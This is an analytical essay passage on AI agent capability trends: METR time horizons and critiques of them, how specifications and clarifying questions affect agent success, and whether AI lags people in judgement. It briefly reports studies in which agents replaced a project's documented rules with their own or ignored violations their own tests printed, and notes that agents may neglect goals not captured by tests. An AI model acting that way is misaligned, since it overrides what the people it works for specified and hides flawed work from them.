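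Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction mostly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and they don't dispute the exponential growth. But the uneven rise in difficulty matters for forecasts, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks of several weeks. If it flattened again, a small improvement would lengthen the horizon sharply, and if it steepened, the horizon would stop growing.

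*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, another reanalysis, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), examined the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. If METR's timings are all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a person who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish the task.

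The trend could also be biased. If stronger people tended to get the harder tasks, their times would make those tasks look too short, and METR would have underestimated the growth. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

For these reasons, the growth rate is much more reliable than any single horizon estimate. Kwa takes the same view of the original paper, and considers the slope of the long-run trend one of its most important results. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, but he writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

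### Outsiders, insiders and real work

The people METR timed were skilled but unfamiliar with the code. To measure the effect of this, Kwa and colleagues compared how long contractors and maintainers took to make a small set of real changes to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers'.

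So a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take somebody who knows the code between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. METR therefore recommends thinking of its tasks as work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. The comparison is also one of the few direct measurements of how much time experience with a particular codebase saves, and in this small sample it saved a great deal.

The difference in speed between contractors and maintainers helps to explain why some figures from inside the AI companies are much lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without help, the tasks its researchers give them. In October 2026 they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which puts the 50% horizon at perhaps three hours, about a ninth of METR's best figure. If the researchers, who know the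 code, judged the length of these tasks by their own pace, we would expect a gap of about that size.

OpenAI's figures also show rapid growth. Its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% seven months later. On a logistic curve with β at 1, this means the horizon grew 2.9-fold, or doubled every 4.6 months, which isn't far from METR's trend. The calculation assumes that researchers gave the agents similar tasks in both months. If researchers chose more ambitious tasks later, as they may well have, the agents improved faster than this. Success rates also differed greatly by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

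Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a much more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data and similar data from Google. He calculates that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's method are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models. His figures imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

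Insiders' speed cannot explain the whole gap. Dividing 33 by the factor of 5 to 18 from the contractor comparison still leaves a factor of roughly two to seven. Naam lists three objections that readers have raised. One is that he did not use measured METR horizons but inferred them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, so any error in that conversion also affects his ratios. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which could be true but does little to weaken a comparison that uses the same models on both sides.

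The remaining objection, that some of the tasks people hand over at work are impossible, fits the data best. Suppose that 15% of the tasks cannot be done as described. An agent then has to succeed at 59% of the possible tasks to reach 50% overall, and at 94% of them to reach 80%. A modest share of impossible tasks would therefore shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon, which is the pattern in the companies' data. For a firm that wants to rely on agents, this is only a partial defence of them, because real work includes impossible and vague requests that somebody has to notice.

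METR's tasks leave out most of that. They are self-contained and well specified, and none involves going back and forth with a person. Their scoring is also more lenient than a colleague's would be. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested agents on issues from large open-source projects, where all the discussion is public. The agents' results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of with an algorithm. Missing context can't explain the drop, because researchers had read every issue to make sure that an agent could solve it without private knowledge.

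Horizons can be very different outside software. Kwa notes that those in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In the other direction, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Agents may therefore still be unable to do some jobs that take a person less than an hour.

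In some fields, the time a task takes people hardly predicts whether a model can do it, so a time horizon means little there. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price was unrelated to whether a model could do it, although price should reflect the hours a job takes. Kwa says he still doesn't know why. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* proposes recording several features of each task alongside human time, above all the combined cost of the people and AI needed to complete it.

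The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole freelance projects, including design, video, architecture and game development, and human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published it in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours, while GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On METR's curve, with β at 1, a model with that horizon would succeed at about 17% of 11.5-hour tasks. Length therefore explains much of the low score, and the visual work and stricter grading presumably explain the rest. Agents have improved so much since then that the score is a poor guide to what they can do now.

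### Length and checkability

On METR's figures, anyone who chose a speciality in mid-2025 because its tasks took a day has already lost that protection. If real work needs a horizon 33 times as long as the benchmark suggests, the loss would come only five doublings later, or about 18 months at the November rate. The trend may not last that long, but anyone whose career plan relies on it stopping soon needs a reason to expect that.

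We can infer much less about work that is hard to score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This counts against the idea that messiness alone will hold agents back for long. But a program could score even the messiest of these tasks, and developers can train a model on anything a program can score.

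*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for features that would explain why models do better at some of METR's tasks than at others of similar length, and found no clear signal. One explanation it offers is that the set is too narrow, since all the tasks are automatically gradable. If agents advance fastest where success is easy to check, comparing only checkable tasks will not reveal it. Epoch AI also cautions that progress on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify may not have sped up as it has in programming and mathematics. METR's November update added some tasks that call for judgement. Models remained weaker at these than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

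## Why is it hard to tell an agent what you want, and will it stay a human task?

Unlike METR's tasks, most work relies on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge that nobody repeats in an instruction. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, drawn from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logs that open-source developers had agreed to share. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary.

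If only people can close such gaps, writing specifications should become more valuable as agents carry out more of the work. Whether only people can close them depends on why they exist.

### Why no contract is complete

Economists call a contract complete if it settles what each side gets for every action in every possible situation. Hardly any real contract does. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

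People leave such gaps because they can't foresee every situation, and trying to foresee more may not be worth the time. They also can't describe some conditions clearly enough for a court to enforce. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and would rather decide then. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to reward functions, the scoring rules developers use to train some AI systems, and conclude that errors in them are routine and largely unavoidable. The same reasons apply to a written request.

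Gaps in instructions do surprisingly little harm between people. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her way. She walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects to be blamed or charged if she breaks it. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms, and courts, customs and reputations help to supply them. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward.

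That robot is less typical of AI now than it was in 2018. Language models have learnt many implied terms from text, and an agent built on one would probably avoid the vase. It is much less likely to know the implied terms of a particular firm, for example that the accountant's software rejects any file containing a currency sign.

### Ten open choices in an invoice export

Suppose this firm asks an agent to add an invoice export to its billing software. The request leaves at least ten choices open: the file format, the date range, whether to include drafts, whether to include cancelled invoices, how to show refunds, whether each row is an invoice or a single item, how to show tax, the currency, the date format, and who may download the file.

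If the agent guesses each choice correctly with probability 0.9, and the guesses are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

So about two times in three, the firm gets an export with something wrong in it, although each guess was a good one.

Better models guess more accurately what people want, but people also give them longer tasks, which leave more choices open. An agent that guesses right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of getting 10 open choices all right (0.9^10). With 99% accuracy and 100 open choices, the chance is about 37% (0.99^100). In both cases the agent makes one wrong guess on average. If the number of open choices grew in proportion to the time horizon, agents would have to halve their error rate each time the horizon doubled to keep roughly the same chance of getting everything right. The number may well grow more slowly, since one decision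 often settles many others. Once a firm has chosen a currency, for example, the agent can use it on every page.

The calculation also treats all ten choices alike. Suppose instead that the agent gets seven of them right 99% of the time and the other three only 69% of the time, which still averages 90%. It then gets all ten right 31% of the time. If the firm states the three hard choices in its request, that rises to 93%, compared with 32% if it states three of the easy ones instead. Much of the skill of specifying is knowing which few choices the agent is most likely to get wrong.

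Longer tasks also mean fewer instructions. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, which takes 2,000 instructions if each covers one hour. At 27 hours each, the longest horizon in Kinniment and colleagues' results, it takes only 74. Each instruction then governs 27 times as much work, so a mistake in it can waste more. (At a 50% horizon, the agent would also fail about half of these tasks for other reasons.)

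Whether people spend more time on specification depends on how long each instruction takes to write. At three minutes each, 2,000 short instructions take 100 hours a year. The 74 long ones also take 100 hours if each needs about 81 minutes, but only 37 hours if each needs 30. The total could still rise if cheaper work leads the firm to order much more of it.

### Guessing and asking

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. It collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of a task's requirements and omitted the other ten. In 41% of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did so for 71% of format requirements, but for only 23% of those that apply in special circumstances,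 such as a warning about the weather. The pea contract had the same kind of gap, because it didn't cover a hurricane.

The guesses were also unstable. After a model update, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, was 48% less likely than an earlier 2024 version to write text that readers could skim. Today's models surely guess better, but a default that nobody wrote down can still change without anyone noticing.

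Writing everything down did not solve the problem. The models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o's average fell to 85% when the prompt contained 19. Newer models can probably handle longer lists. Contract theory gives another reason for caution that doesn't depend on a model's weaknesses. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that paying teachers by their pupils' test scores can lead them to put less effort into things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. An agent given a specification full of precise tests might likewise neglect whatever the person could not turn into a test.

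An agent can also ask the user for missing details. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 bug reports and requests from real software projects, which an AI model had shortened to remove important details. Agents worked from the full version, the short version, or the short version with the chance to question a simulated user who had the full one. When the instructions required agents to ask questions, doing so raised their success rate by up to 74% over the short version alone. Claude Sonnet 4, the model that used the answers best, reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full version.

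However, the agents rarely asked questions when left to decide for themselves. Qwen 3 Coder, which programmed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, never asked any, even when the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success. The quality of the questions also varied. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions per task, while Qwen needed six to learn about as much when it was made to ask. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that a user would not know.

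*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found an even larger loss. Models that passed 75–89% of tasks with complete information passed only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. But in a training experiment from the same paper, rewarding a fairly small model for asking about real gaps and avoiding needless questions made it better at asking and at finishing the tasks, and the improvement carried over to other domains. This counts against the idea that only people can ask good questions.

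The most realistic test so far is *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which has 100 tasks built from software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on the freelance site Upwork. The agent received an incomplete request, put questions to an AI model playing the client, and then built the software without further help. It passed a task only if the software passed every acceptance test. For two models, Li and colleagues also measured success when the agent asked no questions and when it received the complete requirements.

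| Model | No questions | Questions before building | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

These agents were nearly useless to a client when they didn't ask questions. Asking closed more than half of the gap between their results without questions and their results with complete requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna still failed 51 tasks after asking. Judging by the figures, it failed about half of them because it had not learnt or understood what the client wanted, and would have failed the other half anyway. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67% of tasks with questions. It also gave the best answers when tested on what the client wanted, so agents seem to get better at finding out what a client wants as they get better at building it.

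The simulated client, though, could answer from a complete list of requirements, which real clients rarely have. Li and colleagues also left out design work that is hard to judge objectively, where clients presumably find it hardest to say what they want.

Agents need to ask questions early. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied missing information to agents at different points in long tasks. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent had done 10% of the work, while information about the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, asking for any kind of clarification gave worse results than never asking. On a task that takes a person 27 hours, the agent would therefore need to understand the goal within the first 2.7 hours' worth of work. One reason is that a missing requirement can affect the whole architecture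 of a project built from scratch, as *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out.

Real clients don't always state all their requirements early. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, clients revealed on average 69% of the requirements missing from their first request within the first quarter of the conversation, and the other 31% later. Some of the later requirements may have been minor, or the clients may not have thought of them before.

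### When the person doesn't know either

An agent can't learn from a person what the person doesn't know, even if it asks perfect questions. Liu and colleagues built a test around this problem. In one example, payments in an online shop keep timing out, and the owner asks the agent to add a feature that retries them. The shop's records show that most of these payments went through and only the confirmation failed to arrive, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

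The test has 64 tasks in software and research, each with five requirements that an agent can discover from the project's files and records or by running experiments. When all five were written down, eight leading models completed between 61% and 83% of the tasks. When the models had only the owner's partial instruction, they completed between 3% and 28% on the first attempt, and each model's score fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. A simulated user then reported what had gone wrong, such as a double charge, and the agents could try again. After four attempts, the best model had completed 62.5%.

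These figures exaggerate the problem in ordinary work, because Liu and colleagues designed every task to have large gaps. The opening instruction never covered more than two of the five requirements, and in 39% of the tasks it covered none. Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts. In 25 of them, the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In another 21, the agent's own test run had printed the violation, but the agent never fixed it. Asking the agents to plan first didn't help, because they often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

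The agents kept more of their performance on software tasks than on research tasks. In software, breaking an unstated requirement usually produces a visible fault when the program runs, but a study with a missing control group still runs without one. The same advantage for checkable work may be hidden in measurements of time horizons.

The shop owner knows she wants each customer to pay once. She lacks a fact about her payment system, but an agent can look that up. Liu and colleagues judged that the agent could have inferred from the project 52% of the useful requirements that developers added later in the 100 real sessions. With a better agent, those developers would not have needed to give about half of their follow-up instructions. They had to supply the rest themselves, at least if the agent had no other information.

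### Specifications as the main input

Many developers now write the specification before any code exists, a practice called spec-driven development. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public software projects, nearly all of them added since the start of 2025. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes several versions of the practice. Some teams write a specification to start the work, then let the code diverge from it. Others keep the specification up to date and test the code against it. In the most ambitious version, people edit only the specification, and an agent generates the code from it.

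A specification can also cover more than one task. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes documents about a single change from standing rules for the whole system, which agents load at the start of every session. Like implied terms, standing rules can supply some of what a request leaves out. The firm with the invoice export can write down once what its accountant's software accepts, rather than repeat it in every request.

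It is still hard to know when a specification is good enough. Tools supply templates, but *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) notes that these don't help developers judge whether they have written enough, or clearly enough. It offers 40 practices instead, each endorsed by most of the 15 practitioners consulted.

People mostly don't write specifications themselves, though we might expect them to if specification were becoming the main human task. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and found that agents drafted the specifications, while people supplied the intent and corrected the drafts. Many didn't read the whole draft, or had other agents review it. This is risky because one misunderstanding can then enter the specification, the code and the tests. If an agent wrongly assumes that an export should include cancelled invoices, it may write that into the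 specification, build it, and write a test that passes.

About 78% of the specifications that Agarwal and colleagues examined in active projects described how to build the software as well as what it should do. Some interviewees added such detail because they didn't trust the agent with a difficult part, so they may need less of it as agents improve. Other details recorded things the agent couldn't infer, such as business rules.

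Several interviewees said that drafting with an agent helped them work out what they wanted. One reads each draft asking, "is that what I want?" Others with only a vague idea built a prototype first. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit of writing a specification may come less from giving the agent a document than from making the person think before delegating. They found little proof that specifications improve the code. Most interviewees thought agents had become more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models. One team reported on Reddit that, in its comparison, specifications used two to three times as much AI processing and took about twice as long, and that it couldn't prove the code was better.

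### Wanting something and putting it into words

People can have a preference without having put it into words. Perhaps the firm wants refunds in separate rows, or would if someone raised the question. An agent cannot work this out by reasoning alone, because it is a fact about the firm. But it can ask, look at how the accountant laid out last year's figures, or make two sample files and let her pick one. She may find it much easier to choose between the files than to describe the right one in advance.

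Agents are getting better at each of these. The agents in *Ambig-SWE* hardly ever asked questions unprompted, but Anthropic's Claude Code now stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Prompt engineering, or wording requests to suit a particular model, is the skill most exposed to this progress.

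People still make most of the decisions about what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using an AI model to sort the decisions in each. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and the agent already made the rest. People made only 20% of the decisions about execution. These figures show which decisions people chose to keep, but not whether the agent could have made them. They also leave out automated use, where people presumably decide less.

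Contract theory suggests a limit to how far this can go. When the decisions an employee's contract doesn't cover matter more than anything the owner does, the owner can sell her the firm. She then keeps the profits, so she has an incentive to decide well without instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the equivalent for an AI system would be to give it the person's true preferences. But the specification failed to convey those preferences, so somebody has to keep supplying them, or at least confirming the agent's guesses.

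That does not make specification a well-paid skill, because everyone has preferences. An agent that asks good questions raises f, the wage formula's term for the fraction of workers who can do the remaining tasks. The accountant can explain the export to the agent herself, without an analyst to turn her wishes into requirements. One of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees said that the team had relied less on product managers and software architects since it adopted written specifications. This is only one team's impression, but if the argument is right, product managers should be among those who gain, since much of their job is to work out what others want and write it down.

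Their position is stronger where people want different things. If the accountant wants one row per invoice and the sales team wants one row per item, an agent can ask both, discover the conflict and offer a file with two sheets. When no compromise exists, somebody has to decide whose wish counts, which takes goal-setting judgement and the authority to use it.

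## Do AI models lag people in judgement, and is the gap closing?

The argument's third premise is that people do the remaining tasks better than AI does, and many writers consider judgement the most important of these tasks. Todd gives the usual reason for expecting AI to lag, which is that training needs quick scores and many important choices can't be scored quickly.

### Why training may leave a gap

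If a set of software tests takes a minute to run, one computer can grade 1,440 attempts at a programming task in a day, and an AI developer can rent thousands of computers. An expert who needs ten minutes to rate an argument can rate 48 in an eight-hour day. A new company may take five years to produce a single result.

That result is also hard to learn from, because it depends on many decisions and on luck. Suppose choosing the better first product raises a company's chance of survival from 50% to 55%. By the standard sample-size formula, a researcher would have to watch about 1,560 companies make each choice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. One computer could grade as many coding attempts in just over two days.

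Developers can also train models on human ratings, but people sometimes rate an answer higher because it agrees with them. So we might expect models to be strong wherever a program can check the result, and weaker at choices whose quality becomes clear late or never.

METR's tests of new models fit this pattern. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR (2026) found that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 did substantially better on checkable tasks than Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

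### Designing tests and judging arguments

In one of the judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing a useful evaluation is hard because it has to measure something that matters, resist cheating, and be difficult enough that some models pass and others fail, and no program can check all of that.

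Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But it also quotes METR as describing newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true only if a design can pass the bar without being one the staff would use. METR's wording is the better guide, and it implies that models improved a lot in one year and are now close to the bar.

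In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the dataset from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), since METR (2026) lists it as one of five tests in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. The dataset has 951 short critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, philosophy of mind and voting systems. Six people rated the critiques, and one of the six, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of them.

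It assumes that people who can't agree on whether a philosophical theory is true can often agree on whether an objection to it is good. Each critique therefore gets marks from 0 to 1 for how central its target is, how strongly it attacks that target, how correct and clear it is, how much of it is padding, and whether it sticks to a single issue, plus an overall mark.

One of the positions claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This sounds clever but is wrong, because the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, that her beliefs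 are true. Three human raters gave the critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 called it excellent and gave it 0.9.

Cooper and colleagues turn such differences into a loss, where 0 means perfect agreement with the human rater. For any critique that the human found reasonably clear, the loss is

0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × padding + 0.05 × single issue,

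where each term stands for the gap between the model's mark and the human's. In the Aunt Dahlia case, Opus 4 was off by 0.9 on the overall mark, by 0.9 on centrality times strength, and by 1 on correctness, so its loss against Cooper's marks is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73.

That was one of its worst mistakes. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's average loss against Cooper's first marks was 0.139. GPT-5, the best model when the dataset appeared in September 2025, had a loss of 0.208. Two other raters also came closer to Cooper than GPT-5 did.

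These raters worked together on the dataset, so they may share a style of argument that other philosophers do not. The gap was also smaller than a year earlier. The ranking loss below counts only the pairs of critiques that a model puts in the wrong order, and weights each mistake by the difference between the human marks.

| Model | Version | Loss on all marks | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.365 | 0.146 |
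| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.242 | 0.099 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.080 |
| Random marks | | | 0.173 |

If Oesterheld's 0.139 would hold for the whole dataset, the best of these models had closed about two-thirds of GPT-4o's gap in a year. Some of that improvement could come from harsher marking, because the average human mark was only a little over 0.3 and a model could improve by giving lower marks without understanding anything more. But harsher marking doesn't affect the ranking loss, and on that measure GPT-4o was only 16% better than random, while GPT-5 was 54% better than random.

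If progress had continued at the same pace, models would have caught up with Oesterheld in early 2026. According to the November results, models had not caught up with people, so either progress slowed or METR used a stricter human comparison.

### Choosing what to research

Choosing a research project takes goal-setting judgement as well as the evaluative judgement needed to rate an argument. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests goal-setting judgement more directly. It gives groups of AI agents a body of research papers, has them write proposals, and compares the proposals with the ideas that human researchers in the field pursued. It covers machine learning systems, code generation, world models (AI models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research.

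Across six language models and more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human communities. Even groups up to 17 times larger levelled off well below the human level. Giving the agents more background on the field mostly changed how varied their proposals were, and did little to bring them closer to human research. The agents were better at finding the directions a community was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches it chose.

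Some models may have seen the human papers in training, but this is a minor concern. Two of the six could not have, because their training ended before 2026, and they matched more of the human ideas than the later models did. A more serious problem is that the benchmark treats what people did as the standard of good taste. An agent would lose marks for having a better idea than anyone in the field and gain them for following a fashion. So the result shows that agents choose differently from researchers, which is only indirect evidence that they choose worse.

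### Where AI has overtaken people

Doctors have long regarded diagnosis as a matter of clinical judgement. In a preprint that Margondai and colleagues discuss, Nori and colleagues (2025) used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test a Microsoft system that coordinates AI models. The system diagnosed between 80% and 85.5% of cases correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%.

The conditions favoured the AI. Margondai and colleagues point out that the cases were diagnostic extremes, that the physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues, and that the researchers had ties to Microsoft. Access to both would presumably have narrowed the gap of 60 percentage points or more, but the study did not measure by how much, or how the AI and physicians would compare on ordinary cases.

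In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's terms, however, diagnosis is mostly prediction, and payoff judgement begins when the physician decides what to do about the disease. A correct diagnosis doesn't settle whether surgery is worth the risk for a frail 85-year-old with a slow-growing cancer. The study didn't test such decisions. It does show that a skill people called judgement can turn out to be largely prediction, and the same might be true of other skills on the usual lists.

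AI has come close to people on some broader professional work too. Margondai and colleagues describe GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals averaging fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. They rated the best 2025 model's work at least as good as the human expert's in just under half of cases, roughly three times the share for the previous year's models. The graders did not agree with each other very well, so the increase is more informative than the share itself.

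Forecasting lies between diagnosis and research taste. A forecaster has to weigh incomplete evidence, but the outcome eventually becomes known, so developers can train models on past questions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) does this for research. A model receives a research goal and two ideas, and predicts which idea will score better on a benchmark. After training on past examples, models with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, predicted this better than the leading general models. Some of the skill carried over to benchmarks outside language processing. The comparison was with other models, so it doesn't show whether the small models are better than researchers. It does suggest that the general models were limited more by a lack of training in this kind of judgement than by their size.

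*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a model which ideas will matter. The model, called Scientific Judge, was trained to predict which papers other researchers would cite more. The Judge improved with more data and a larger model, and its skill extended to later years and to fields outside its training. It kept its advantage when the papers being compared matched in author background, institution, date and topic, which suggests it learnt more than that famous authors get cited. The Judge then supplied the rewards for training a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. The Thinker's ideas received higher ratings for likely impact than those of strong general models, but a high rating doesn't show that an idea would succeed in an experiment.

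Citations are an imperfect measure of merit, since people also cite papers because they are fashionable or contain a mistake that many want to correct. A model trained on citations may learn to pick popular ideas rather than important ones. Human researchers who want jobs and grants are tempted to do the same.

### What separates the two groups

Three things could explain where AI leads and where it lags: how soon feedback arrives, how much recorded human judgement there is to learn from, and how much experts agree on what is good.

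| Task | How AI does | When the answer arrives | Records to learn from | Agreement on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing very hard cases | Well ahead of generalists without search or colleagues | Already known | Very many | High once the answer is known |
| Picking the idea that scores better | Good after training | After an experiment | Many | The score settles it |
| Predicting citations | Good after training | After years | Very many | The count settles it |
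| Rating philosophical critiques | Behind people | Never | About 1,500 ratings in the dataset | High after discussion |
| Designing AI evaluations | Borderline | After months of use | Few | Unclear |
| Proposing research approaches | Well behind, if people are the standard | After years | Many papers, few rejected ideas | Often low |

The speed of feedback explains less than Todd's argument suggests. Citations take years to accumulate, but a model learnt to predict them by studying old papers whose citation counts were already known. Delay is still an obstacle when the world changes in the meantime, since what worked for a software company in 2016 may be bad advice for one that uses AI agents. It also slows training when a model has to try new things and see what happens.

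The amount of recorded judgement fits the table better, but quantity alone isn't enough. The agents in *IdeaTaste* could search a whole body of research and still chose differently from people. Papers seldom record the ideas that researchers dropped, so a reader can't tell what those ideas would have achieved. Benchmark comparisons are more instructive because researchers have tested both ideas in the same way. Todd's observation that nobody has recorded every step founders take therefore holds up better than his point about waiting for years. But even a complete diary of a company wouldn't show what would have happened if the founder had chosen differently.

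*IdeaTaste* also tested general models, whereas the successes at predicting results and citations came from models trained for those tasks. So part of the gap in research taste may exist only because few people have tried to close it. Choosing between two finished ideas is easier than thinking of a good one, so a model could get much better at choosing ideas while still being poor at coming up with them.

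GPT-5 also lagged expert raters at marking critiques, even though the experts largely agreed with each other. Cooper and colleagues had four raters mark the same 52 critiques, with two more marking some of them, and then discuss their differences for seven or eight hours. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, even in a case where raters held opposite views on whether the critique's conclusion was correct. Before the discussion, each rater's marks differed from the final average by between 0.08 and 0.13, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5. This comparison favours the raters, because their own marks went into that average.

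Agreement also matters because nobody can measure a gap in judgement unless people agree on the right answer. Suppose two product managers disagree about whether the film app needs favourites or a dark theme. Siding with one of them doesn't put a model behind the other. Part of their disagreement may be about facts, such as which feature would keep more users. The firm can settle that part by giving each feature to a different group of users and recording what they do, and those records could also train a model. The rest may be about what the app is for. On that question, a model can predict what the owner wants but can't do better than the owner, whose wishes define the right answer.

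The best single predictor of where AI will catch up seems to be whether someone has records that link choices, including the rejected ones, to results. But few such records exist for the design of AI evaluations, and models still went from clearly failing at it to borderline in a year, presumably because general improvements carried over.

It is uncertain how much training on checkable tasks improves judgement on other questions. Cooper and colleagues compared versions of the same model with and without long written reasoning, which developers train mainly on mathematics and code. Reasoning made little difference. It cut the ranking loss (lower is better) of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086, but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. Their best guess is that this training does not generalise to philosophical questions. Their own ranking gives some reason to doubt this, because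 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.094, well ahead of the 0.127 of GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model released the same month. The two models may also differ in other ways.

### How much one round of tests can show

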